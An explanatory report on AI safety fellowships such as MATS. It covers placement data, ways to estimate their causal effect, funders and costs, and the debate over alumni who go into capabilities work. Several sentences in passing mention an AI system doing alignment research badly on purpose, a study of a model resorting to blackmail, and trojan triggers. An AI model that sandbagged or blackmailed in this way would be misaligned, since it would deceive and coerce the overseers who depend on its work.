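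The other explanation is a shortage of jobs. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. These organisations hired only people who could work with little help. A few larger organisations had room to grow but could not get approval for more posts. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026.

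Both explanations may apply to the same person. The interviewees put more trust in having worked with someone, or in a strong reference from a colleague they knew, than in credentials, interviews or even publications. Some thought three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently. A second fellowship therefore gives someone more practice and gives another possible employer time to watch them. Some employers asked for four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

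LinkedIn profiles show which jobs people took but not which ones they applied for, so the dataset can't show whether returning fellows had looked for a job first. A program could ask them. If most had applied and been rejected, the field would need more jobs and supervisors, and adding fellowships would only lengthen the wait. Nearly nine in ten people in the dataset had not done another fellowship, but some of them may have left the field because they couldn't find a job.

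### Why placement rates don't show cause

These figures describe what alumni did next. A program's effect is the difference between that and the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have done if the program had not accepted them. Programs choose applicants who already have skills, motivation and often a research record, and who might do well without any help.

Nearly a third of MATS's 2024 respondents would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be reporting the effects of its selection as effects of the program. This is plausible, but someone willing to work unpaid might still struggle to find a mentor.

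MATS also asked alumni how it had affected their publications, and 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure combines the two answers, so it doesn't show how many chose "probably". Some alumni thought MATS had only sped up publication, by one to six months for 14% and by more than six months for 10%.

A program can create something new or speed up something that would have happened anyway. Hobbhahn claims that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how networks develop during training, thinks its line of research would probably have started without MATS, but more than a year later. Kidd says that MATS mainly aims to speed people up. He also argues that the strongest applicants would take a better option, such as an immediate job, if they had one. That is a good reason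 to think MATS was their best choice at the time, but it doesn't show how long they would have taken to find a job without it.

The effect on the field also depends on who would have got the job instead. If a program helps one candidate beat another who would have done the work equally well, the field gains very little. How often this happens depends on what employers are short of. The 23 interviews suggest that they lack people who can work independently, so a fellowship that teaches independence could fill a post that might otherwise stay empty. A fellowship that mainly provides a good reference is more likely to change only who gets hired, though it may still save employers time searching for and assessing candidates.

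When an organisation hires a fellow, the program could ask the hiring manager who else reached the final round and what the organisation would have done without this applicant. The answers would help show how much the program contributed to the hire. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours has come close to this, reporting that 15 of its headhunting placements went to people the employer wasn't otherwise considering.

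### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposes estimating a program's effect with regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups are probably much alike, so a sharp difference in their later careers is likely to come from the program.

There is some evidence that small differences in ratings mean little. A senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers, then rated them again later based on how they had done. The average rating stayed almost the same, but individual ratings typically changed by well over a point on a ten-point scale. The two strongest performers were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is only one person's judgment, though it is consistent with the weak link between MATS's application data and its mentors'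 ratings.

Suppose a program scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone who gets at least 70. Forty people score 70 to 74 and get in, and 40 score 65 to 69 and don't. Eighteen months later, 28 of the first group and 20 of the second work full-time on safety. The program could truthfully advertise a 70% placement rate for the first group, but half of the second group also work full-time on safety, so the difference is only 20 percentage points.

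Part of that difference may come from the applicants, because the first group scored about five points higher on average. Researchers would estimate how the chance of a safety job changes with the score on each side of the cut-off of 70, then measure the jump there. If the chance is one percentage point higher for each extra point of score, the applicants' scores account for five of the 20 percentage points and the program's effect is about 15.

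With 40 people in each group, chance could also easily put the 20-point difference off by 21 points in either direction, so the program might have had no effect. With 200 in each group, the margin would shrink to about nine points. Estimating the trend in scores would add more uncertainty. Most programs are too small to do this alone. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so programs would have to combine their data and agree on what counts as a safety job.

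MATS's composite score would be hard to use for such a study. MATS sent roughly the top 600 applicants on to the streams, but most of them didn't get a place. Suppose one in ten applicants just above the cut-off became a fellow, and the fellowship raised their chance of a safety job by 30 points. The average chance for the whole group would then rise by only three points. A study would need more than 4,000 people on each side of the cut-off to detect that reliably, and MATS had 2,203 applicants in total. It would work better to compare the last people whom streams offered places with the first people on their waiting lists. The waiting lists had only 63 people in summer 2026, so MATS would need to combine several rounds.

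Rejected applicants can also join another program. MATS rejected yeedrag, for example, but Astra made them an offer. If a fellowship raises someone's chance of a safety job by 30 percentage points, and a third of narrowly rejected applicants get an equally useful place elsewhere, the measured difference between accepted and narrowly rejected applicants would be 20 points. That is the right number for a donor who wants to know what one program adds, but it understates what all the fellowships achieve together.

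The method also measures the effect only on people near the cut-off. An ML4Good organiser objected that a program may be worth running mainly for the best three of its 15 participants, and that nobody comparable to them is rejected. Another commenter suggested that a few people may account for much of a program's impact. Thomas-Walters replied to the second commenter that the strongest people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may do more for those who only just get in. None of the three offered data. A funder could use the study to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it would be less useful for deciding whether the whole program should exist.

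Comparing the later careers of accepted and rejected applicants with similar scores would take fairly little work, since programs already have the scores and researchers could find many of the outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Applicants gave their data for a different purpose, so programs would need fresh consent or another legal basis. A program might also run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results looked good. To guard against bias, researchers could publish their method beforehand and have someone who doesn't know who was accepted judge which applicants now work on safety.

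### Lotteries and rejected applicants

A lottery gives stronger evidence because chance alone decides who gets in. A program might give 50 places to its clear first choices, then draw lots for another 50 among 100 applicants it can't confidently separate. Researchers could then compare the careers of winners and losers without modelling the scores. The comparison would still measure the program's effect only on the people in the draw.

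Kidd opposes running a lottery at MATS. He expects AGI within a few years and thinks that even slightly weaker fellows would waste the time of mentors, who are unpaid and hard to replace. Mentors choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept others. The most important results, such as new organisations, can also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

These are good objections to drawing lots among all applicants. They are weaker when a mentor has room for two people and would be happy with any of three. A lottery may also feel unfair to someone who would otherwise have got in, although a program could explain the rules in advance and certify that the losers had reached the final pool. Kidd's objections don't rule out studying past applicants, which wouldn't change who got a place.

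The easiest option is to follow up rejected applicants without a lottery or a cut-off. A program could pay each of them $50 to answer a short survey, then compare their jobs with those of its fellows. The fellows were stronger applicants on average, so the comparison would probably make the program look better than it is. If fellows still did no better, that would be worrying. Programs could make the comparison fairer by including only the strongest rejected applicants and by looking up the jobs of those who didn't reply.

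### Evidence from accelerators, grants and coding bootcamps

Researchers have used these methods on similar programs in other fields. *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) used the cut-off method to study Start-Up Chile, a startup accelerator. Some companies got only funding and office space, while others were also taught how to run a business. The combination significantly improved companies' performance, but the paper found no evidence that funding and office space helped on their own.

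A fellowship also combines a stipend and a desk with mentoring. The result from Chile suggests that evaluators should study these parts separately, perhaps by comparing fellows with people who received a research grant but no mentor. Stipends may still matter for fellows because they let people leave their jobs. Having to leave a job may be less of an obstacle for a founder who has already started a company.

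Early-career research grants are closer to fellowships. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared researchers in the Netherlands who had narrowly won a grant soon after their doctorate with those who had narrowly missed one. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding. Part of the gap arose because people who missed out applied for other grants less often. The researchers found no evidence that the first grant helped winners later by improving their work.

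If rejected applicants become discouraged and stop applying, fellows will look more successful than near-misses even if the fellowship taught them nothing, because the gap would include the harm done by rejection. A letter encouraging strong rejected applicants to try again might reduce that harm for far less than the cost of a place. The grant study also suggests that being chosen can itself help a career, which fits the 30 MATS alumni who credited a stronger résumé.

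Coding bootcamps show that lotteries are practical when a course has too many applicants. Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak, in *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, studied an intensive part-time course for women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá. The organisers offered a random subset of applicants a place and a scholarship that covered most of the tuition. Soon after the course ended, women who had been offered a place had better programming skills than those who hadn't. ARENA already tests applicants' coding, so several weeks later it could give the same test to participants and to applicants who narrowly missed a place. A gain in skill would not prove that ARENA leads to more safety jobs, but it would be better evidence than participants' self-ratings.

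The World Bank also ran a randomised trial of a bootcamp in Medellín, Colombia. In Beirut and Nairobi, where conditions were less suited to a trial, it used focus groups instead. It gave participants in all three cities the same surveys at the start and end so that it could compare the results. Similarly, small AI safety programs with enough applicants could run a lottery, and the others could at least use the same survey questions and follow-up period.

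## Costs, funders and cost-effectiveness

Most AI safety training is free to participants because a few philanthropists pay for it. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, on its grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, though research organisations probably received most of that.

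Grants for training are smaller. Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, recommended all the grants in the table. The figures come from its database, including *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, and from Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025).

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh rounds (June 2024) |
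| GovAI | $2,995,207 | General support (February 2025) |
| ERA | $2,344,072 | AI fellowships (2025) |
| MATS | $2,321,550 | Extensions for winter 2024–25 fellows (March 2025) |
| LISA | $1,647,005 | General support (2025) |
| Training for Good | $461,069 | Operating costs and an EU technology policy fellowship |
| Cambridge AI Safety Hub | $209,765 | Operating costs |
| AI Safety Argentina | $77,000 | Research scholarships |

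The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI work of all kinds, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The fund estimated in its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* that the main track of its 2026 round would distribute $10 million to $20 million.

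Companies pay for their own fellowships. Governments mostly pay for doctorates, such as those at Britain's 12 AI training centres.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which EA Funds hosted, is closing. Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back, and EA Funds launched a Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team. According to EA Funds, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The average grant was about $43,000, roughly what it costs MATS to add one fellow.

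The old managers will direct up to three quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that pools money from several donors. The rest will go to the new Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds puts the new fund's seed grant at about $1 million, so the whole balance was probably around $4 million.

One manager said he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable. He also found that the grants that excited him most, such as those to individuals or companies, often created legal work for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds, so he had begun to limit what he would consider. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers chose not to pass on its name because they thought its record reflected their own judgment.

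This matters to trainees because the old fund paid for MATS extensions and supported AI Safety Camp. Individuals can still apply to either new scheme. The Transformative AI Fund takes applications at any time and will usually give less than $150,000. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, several times what the old fund gave in an average year.

A new training program may find it harder to get money from the Transformative AI Fund than a new employer would. EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of fellowships and courses but too few organisations to hire the people who finish them.

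Small donors have lost some guidance. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity can't apply its assessment of the old fund to the new one, and that Longview Philanthropy is closing a similar fund.

### Relying on a few donors

Money from different funders often comes from the same people. Moskovitz and Tallinn both donate to Lightcone Commons, and Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds $602,000 for its operating costs in 2025. A program that Coefficient Giving rejects can apply to other funders, which have different evaluators. But if Moskovitz gave less, several funders would have less money at once, much as FTX's collapse in 2022 hurt many programs.

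MATS received at least four sets of grants from Open Philanthropy between November 2023 and March 2025. Short grants let the funder respond quickly if a round goes badly, but they make planning harder for MATS, which has to recruit mentors and find housing months ahead.

Funders' preferences can also influence what programs teach, and they were one influence on MATS's choice of mentors in 2023. MATS now hosts a stream in which fellows work as junior grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, its main funder, and help plan future calls for proposals. Fellows learn a skill the field needs, but MATS has an interest in how Coefficient Giving spends its money.

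The Survival and Flourishing Fund involves more people in judging applicants, even though most of its money comes from Tallinn. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes its "S-Process", in which each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do. The funder then decides how much weight to give each recommender. One enthusiastic recommender may therefore be enough to get an unusual program funded.

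New money may reduce programs' reliance on Moskovitz and Tallinn. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. Much of this would come from people at AI companies, so programs would depend on how well those companies did.

### Cost per participant

Programs' costs are hard to compare because they cover different things. Anthropic's fellowship terms for early 2026 are the easiest to add up. The stipend is $3,850 a week for 17 weeks, or $65,450, and computing is $15,000 a month for four months, or $60,000. The total is about $125,000 per fellow, before benefits, office space and mentors' salaries.

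Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800 when he was raising money for 2026. This marginal cost may leave out some of the staff and offices that MATS would need anyway. Stipends and computing make up $27,000 of the $40,800 at summer 2026 rates.

Costs will be higher for some fellows in winter 2027, when stipends are $19,200 and technical fellows can spend up to $48,000 on computing in three months. Extensions add to these costs. If MATS filled the 80 places it planned for winter 2024–25 and three quarters of those fellows stayed on, Open Philanthropy's grant for extensions was about $39,000 for each fellow who stayed.

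A five-week bootcamp like ARENA, run in London for 30 people, might cost roughly $13,000 per participant. Housing, food and local transport at $200 a day would come to $7,000, and flights and visas would add $1,000. Teachers, staff and office space might cost $150,000 in total, or $5,000 per participant. If these shared costs were twice as high, the total per participant would be $18,000.

AI Safety Camp raised about $65,500 for its 2025 edition, which had 156 team members. That is about $420 per team member, not counting the unpaid work of research leads. If 31 leads each worked ten hours a week for 13 weeks, they contributed about 4,000 hours. Valued at the $40 an hour that MATS pays its fellows, their work would add about $161,000 and raise the cost to about $1,450 per team member.

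| Program | Cost per participant | Length | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, cash only | $420 | 13 weeks, part-time | $32 |
| AI Safety Camp, with leads' time | $1,450 | 13 weeks, part-time | $112 |
| Bootcamp, rough budget | $13,000 | 5 weeks | $2,600 |
| MATS, additional fellow | $40,800 | 12 weeks | $3,400 |
| Anthropic Fellows | $125,000 | 17 weeks | $7,400 |

Participants have costs too. An engineer earning $150,000 a year who takes five weeks of unpaid leave for a bootcamp gives up about $14,000 in pay, which is more than the program would spend on them in this budget.

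### What a new researcher costs

Funders care more about the cost of adding a researcher to the field than about the cost of a place. Arb Research's estimate for AI Safety Camp divides one number by another:

cost per new researcher = cost per participant ÷ share of participants who become researchers because of the camp

If the camp costs $600 to $3,000 per participant and 5–10% become researchers, each new researcher costs between $6,000 ($600 ÷ 0.10) and $60,000 ($3,000 ÷ 0.05). Arb's early result of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher fits a cost of about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant.

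Arb's directors had reasons to see the camp favourably, since it had commissioned their assessment and they had been participants. The data were also limited. If the four survey respondents who called the camp pivotal were the only researchers it produced among its 249 past participants, each one cost about $75,000 to $93,000. This assumption is pessimistic, since some people who didn't reply may also have become researchers.

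The estimate also leaves out the cost of later training. Some camp participants went on to MATS, and adding $40,800 for that raises Arb's range to roughly $53,000 to $71,000. An estimate that credits the camp with a participant's whole career should include this cost.

By this measure, MATS costs more than the lowest estimates for the camp. Even if every additional fellow became a researcher only because of MATS, each would cost $40,800. But this measure treats all researchers as equally valuable, and MATS may get people into better work or get them there sooner.

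### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a method that tries to account for these differences. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work today by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. For each participant, the Center for AI Safety adds up the value of research over the next 60 years:

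QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

A program's benefit is the total with the program minus the total without it. Scientist-equivalence is 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or doctoral student. Relevance is 1 for adversarial robustness and 10 for trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Ability is measured relative to the average machine learning researcher.

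The Center for AI Safety estimated 4.7 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per $1 million for the Atlas Fellowship, a program for high school students, 140 for a university student group, 340 for undergraduate research stipends and 29,000 for a social event at the NeurIPS conference. Its *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) estimated 170 for paying a talented scientist to study trojans for a year.

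The social did so well because it cost only $5,200 and reached many established researchers. The Center very roughly estimated how many people stayed for more than five minutes, then assumed that each would shift their later research very slightly towards topics the Center favours. These small shifts add up across many people and years, especially if some of the people are professors. The Center called its way of estimating the shifts "not a robust method" and suggested comparing participants' research with a control group's.

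In one of the Center's worked examples, a $100,000 program reaches 100 researchers whose work has no relevance to safety, and 1% of them switch to adversarial robustness for 60 years. That produces 100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million. The table shows how the result depends on these assumptions.

| Assumptions | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The Center's worked example | 60 | 600 |
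| Research is worth 20% less each year | 4.5 | 45 |
| Same discount, but half as many people switch | 2.2 | 22 |
| Same discount, but they switch to trojans | 45 | 450 |
| Same discount, but they start eight years later | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Research is worth 30% less each year | 2.8 | 28 |

The time discount matters most here. The Center uses 20% a year as its default, which reduces 60 years of research to the equivalent of four and a half. The discount seems to explain nearly all of a similar drop in the Center's estimate for the NeurIPS social, which fell from 394,000 QARYs per $1 million to 29,000 when the Center accounted for productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount.

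The Center argues that early work can shape a small field as it grows, and it considers even a 30% annual discount rate on research plausible. Others think that the most useful safety research will need more advanced models, so later work could be worth more. Evidence from training programs can't settle this disagreement. If research loses 20% of its value each year, one research year today is worth six research years eight years from now, but if research gains 20% each year, it is worth less than a quarter of one.

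Relevance also depends on judgment. For example, a funder who thought trojans were no more important than adversarial robustness would lower the figure in the fourth row of the table to 45.

The discount also implies a value for speeding people up, which Kidd says is MATS's main aim. At 20% a year, a career that starts now is worth a quarter more than the same career starting next year. A program that starts every participant a year earlier is therefore worth as much as one in which a fifth of participants would otherwise never have done safety research and the rest would have started just as soon without it.

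A major limitation of the QARY is that it counts only research. It gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, and Horizon's placements in Congress would score close to zero.

### Training when AI is advancing quickly

Rapid AI progress may leave fewer years in which a new researcher's work can make a difference. The table assumes that a MATS fellow starts useful work after six months and a doctoral student after five years, and that one in five people in each group would not have done the research otherwise. It uses the Center's weight of 0.1 for research during a doctorate. Open Philanthropy's doctoral awards cost about $226,000 per student.

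| Useful years left | Cost per extra research year, fellowship | Cost per extra research year, doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $14,000 | $108,000 |
| 10 | $21,000 | $205,000 |
| 5 | $45,000 | $2.3 million |

Both the doctorate and the 12-week program become more expensive as the time left for useful work shrinks, but the doctorate's cost rises far more. The comparison may undervalue doctorates. It counts a student's papers as worth a tenth of a scientist's, though a good student's may be worth much more. It also assumes that both groups are equally capable afterwards, although five years of training probably teaches more than 12 weeks. Still, someone who expects only five useful years would need a strong reason to choose the doctorate.

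Short timelines also affect how people already in the field should spend their time. Asya argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that some people in technical or policy jobs could do more good by helping others enter the field. This argument is more convincing if newcomers have ten years to contribute than if they have two.

AI systems have also begun to do some junior research. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that do safety research. Agents are probably best at the tasks that programs often give beginners, such as reproducing a paper or running many versions of the same experiment. If they can do these tasks cheaply, a funder may get more research by spending on computing than on another fellow. Computing already accounts for almost half of the $125,000 cost of an Anthropic fellow.

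The opposing argument is that people are still needed to choose the questions and check the answers. An agent that produces ten times as many results also gives researchers ten times as much to check. Some results will look right but be wrong, as can happen in ARENA's patching exercise. An AI system with harmful goals might also do alignment research badly on purpose, and a second copy of the same system would be little help in checking the work.

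If this is right, automation could make some trained people more valuable even when time is short. A researcher who gets three times as much done with agents would do 12 years of unassisted work in four. The gain depends on the researcher telling good results from bad ones, a skill beginners have usually learned by doing the junior work that agents are taking over. Programs could instead teach it by having fellows check agents' experiments and look for planted mistakes.

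## Alumni in capabilities work and the net-impact debate

Estimates of a program's cost per new researcher count every researcher as a gain. Critics think some are a loss because they end up building the systems that safety researchers worry about.

Frontier labs hire for many of the skills that programs teach. Buck Shlegeris thought Redwood's bootcamp would have been about as useful to someone who wanted to build more capable AI. Programs also add to the labs' prestige. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists "joining leading AI labs" among alumni achievements, alongside writing papers and founding organisations. Paid fellowships with famous mentors also attract some people who care more about a career in AI than about preventing a catastrophe.

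Oliver Habryka, a blunt critic of these programs who recommended against a grant to AI Safety Camp, has said that half the people finishing a MATS round couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. In a comment on Asya's 2026 post defending training work, he proposed judging programs by whether they put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on, rather than in places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power for themselves.

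Another critic always advises promising software engineers who ask about working at a frontier lab not to do it, arguing that the labs mainly produce research that speeds up capabilities and that none is on track to solve the hard parts of alignment. On that view, a fellowship that leads to a job at Anthropic has failed, whichever team hired the fellow.

The broadest version of the criticism blames the movement for the existence of the labs. One commenter on Asya's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if the labs count against those efforts, the efforts have probably done much more harm than good. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must count the benefits as broadly, including a long public record of taking the danger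 seriously. Asya agreed, and guessed that without the movement the world would face the same risks with less awareness of them.

This argument is mostly about the past. A funder deciding whether to pay for another round needs to know what that round would add. Asya expects new programs to speed up AI very little, because so much other money and talent is now going into it.

### How many alumni work on capabilities

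In MATS's 2024 survey, three alumni who had finished the full program said they worked or interned on capabilities, and they described the work in mixed terms. That is about 4% of the 72 replies, close to the 3.7% that MATS quoted in a discussion that year. A commenter on Asya's post cited 1.4% from MATS's analysis of its alumni, which would be one person. These counts are very small, and more than half of alumni didn't reply.

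A newer, less favorable figure comes from a commenter on the same post, who called MATS fellows "our alumni" and said career data collected over time showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. MATS now says 631 people have taken part and 75% of alumni work in alignment, transparency and security. If that 75% is about 473 people, the eight-to-one ratio implies about 59 in capabilities, or 9% of all participants. This is only a rough estimate because the two statements may rest on different data.

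Christopher Clay compiled 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and arrived at a lower figure. He estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams. The estimate may include lawyers and recruiters as well as people who train models. It also covers programs such as GovAI and Tarbell, whose fellows study policy or journalism and seem less likely to get engineering jobs at a lab.

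MATS's lists of employers give little indication of how many alumni work at the AI labs. In its autumn 2025 call for applications, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND and Redwood, so the labs could have employed 40 of them or 160. The lab figures in its 2025 survey are also unreliable. The share of alumni that MATS reports as working in safety has fallen from about 80% in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* to 75%. MATS doesn't say what the others do, though some are presumably studying or looking for work.

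Anthropic says that more than 35% of its past fellows joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. The figure reflects the jobs they were hired for, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety. Its reinforcement learning track now prepares other fellows for capabilities work.

Nobody has published figures on how many alumni leave safety work years later. Someone could join a lab's safety team and move to a product team after two years, and no survey so far would show it. Clay says the LinkedIn data could show what share of alumni are still in safety after one, two or three years, and which fellowships feed which labs. MATS mentioned one alumnus who moved in the other direction, joining a lab's capabilities team and transferring to safety work as soon as possible.

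Most fellows in the 2024 MATS extension hoped to join a frontier lab, but *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports no clear case of a fellow doing so by that December. Of the 18 people who answered, about 11 were working full-time on safety, and one was building skills in an industry job outside it. This check came after five months, so it would miss anyone a lab hired later.

### Does safety work at a lab speed up capabilities?

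Ryan Kidd of MATS accepts much of the critics' premise. Around the start of 2026, he said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that all safety work is capabilities work. The podcast's host has donated to MATS. People often compare capabilities research to a plane's engine and safety research to its steering. Kidd argued that once a plane lands where passengers want to go, more people get on and somebody builds a faster engine.

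Kidd's example was RLHF, which researchers developed partly to make models safer and which helped make ChatGPT a success. He was undecided about whether RLHF had sped up AI unnecessarily. He thought someone else would soon have found it, and that delaying ChatGPT by a year or two would have gained little because so few people worked on safety at the time. Safety research also grew quickly afterwards, and some of it needed the larger models that followed.

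One commenter on Asya's post worried about alignment work that only keeps today's models reliable. If companies always release systems slightly more powerful than current safety methods can handle, better methods would lead them to release stronger systems, and the gap would never close. The commenter thought MATS focused too much on this work and too little on what a much more intelligent system ought to do. MATS's theory track is one response, but it is much smaller than the empirical track.

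The effect probably differs a lot between projects. A method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. A study showing that a model will resort to blackmail, like the one Anthropic's fellows worked on, has less commercial value and might give the company a reason to delay a release.

Much safety research also doesn't need a lab. Kidd said fellows do excellent interpretability work on open models slightly behind the best ones. He thought scalable oversight, which is work on supervising stronger models, was different because researchers need to see where the supervision starts to fail. The argument that people must join a lab to do useful research is therefore fairly strong for scalable oversight but weak for most interpretability.

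### Would they have joined a lab anyway?

In 2023, MATS argued that it was sending few extra people into AI. Its median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only about 10% were undergraduates. MATS believed most would have worked in AI anyway, so the program was more likely to move them towards safety than to add to the number of people building AI. It also thought one more safety researcher was worth five to ten median capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers worked on unimportant things such as image generation.

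These two arguments are somewhat in tension. A student who would otherwise have worked on image generation might use a MATS mentor's reference to get a job at a frontier lab. If that job is in capabilities, the program has moved the student from fairly harmless work to more consequential work. This is a realistic worry, since some alumni credit MATS with a stronger résumé or a mentor's reference. But if the lab would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, the extra harm is only the difference between the two candidates.

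Supporters say that the programs greatly change people's careers. Asya reports that 60% of respondents to Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey named a program or organisation her team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a similar figure and says the field probably would not have grown nearly as much without such work. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, which therefore has an interest in the answer.

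If programs influence careers that strongly, they can't take credit for the safety researchers without also accepting responsibility for the alumni who went into capabilities. Coefficient Giving surveyed people who already did work it thought valuable, or who seemed likely to, so the survey probably missed anyone a program had helped into an ordinary capabilities job.

### Can a safety-minded employee change a lab?

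Neel Nanda, who admitted that working at Google DeepMind biased him, thought it extremely important for whoever builds AGI to have an excellent alignment team. He also considered the labs' alignment teams good places for new researchers to learn. He agreed that it would be bad if MATS fellows were joining capabilities teams.

A commenter on Asya's post suggested that capabilities researchers who understand the risks might be more willing to switch to safety if new evidence appeared. The commenter acknowledged that these researchers might instead use what they had learned about safety to improve their company's models, but thought the overall effect was probably good.

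The opposing argument is about incentives. One critic of MATS doubted that lab researchers could judge whether their own presence did good, since their jobs depend on believing that it does. MATS was sympathetic to the worry that young researchers might lose their commitment at a lab or find it hard to raise the alarm, and in 2024 it planned a workshop on lab safety culture.

Kidd called the race between the companies "very reckless" but described it as a collective action problem that mainly governments would have to solve. If he is right, a few hundred alumni inside the labs can't do much about the pace. They might still affect narrower decisions, such as which tests a model has to pass before release. No one has collected cases where alumni changed such a decision, so both sides rely on general arguments about how companies behave.

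### A break-even rule

A simple rule shows how much each of these disputes matters. A program does more good than harm if

*S* × *v* > *C* × *h*

*S* is the number of extra safety workers, and *v* is the good each one does. *C* is the number of extra capabilities workers, and *h* is the harm each one does. "Extra" workers are those who wouldn't have done that kind of work without the program.

Only the ratio of *v* to *h* matters. One commenter on Asya's post illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 people to each group, capabilities research grows by 5% and safety research by 50%. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. If percentage growth is what counts, one new safety researcher makes up for ten new capabilities researchers.

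The commenter who called MATS fellows "our alumni" thought 10 was a reasonable figure but put it closer to 100. Another commenter thought one more technical alignment researcher was unlikely to make much difference, which would imply a far lower figure. The calculation also assumes that growth in safety research can make up for faster progress in capabilities. Someone who thinks the field mainly needs more time would reject that assumption.

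The next table applies the rule to 100 hypothetical alumni. Eighty work in safety, half of them at labs, and ten work in capabilities, which matches the eight-to-one ratio. The other ten do something else. One capabilities worker does 1 unit of harm.

| Input | Optimist | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safety workers | 40 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Extra capabilities workers | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Good done by one safety worker | 10 | 1 |
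| Safety work at labs | As good as other safety work | As harmful as capabilities work |
| Total good | 400 | 8 |
| Total harm | 2 | 18 |
| Result | +398 | −10 |

The critic's total good is only 8 because half of the 16 extra safety workers work at labs, where the critic counts them as doing harm. The table below replaces the critic's inputs with the optimist's, one at a time.

| Input changed | Good | Harm | Result |
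|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 18 | −10 |
| Extra safety workers | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Extra capabilities workers | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Safety work at labs | 16 | 10 | +6 |
| Good done by one safety worker | 80 | 18 | +62 |

The optimist's value for safety work makes the critic's result positive by a wide margin. The optimist's view that safety work at labs is good also makes it positive, but the optimist's number of people does not. The optimist's result is harder to overturn. Making it negative takes both the critic's lower value for safety work and the critic's view that lab safety work is harmful, and even then the total is only −2.

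So the share of alumni in capabilities jobs matters less than the debate suggests, at least if it is near 9%. Moves into capabilities years later could change this for someone who puts a low value on safety work. If one safety worker does as much good as one capabilities worker does harm, and lab safety work counts as good, the critic's other numbers give 16 safety workers against 10 capabilities workers. If three of those 16 later moved into capabilities, the program would only break even. On the optimist's numbers, 37 of the 40 extra safety workers would have to move before the result turned negative.

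The rule leaves out the prestige that programs give to labs, which may help the labs recruit people who never attended a program. It also treats all capabilities jobs as equally harmful.

### Screening for motives

Programs can try to screen out applicants who mainly want a job in AI. In 2023, MATS tried to do this by advertising mostly through AI safety channels, asking applicants hard questions about safety, expecting them to know the material of an introductory course, and paying much less than an industry internship.

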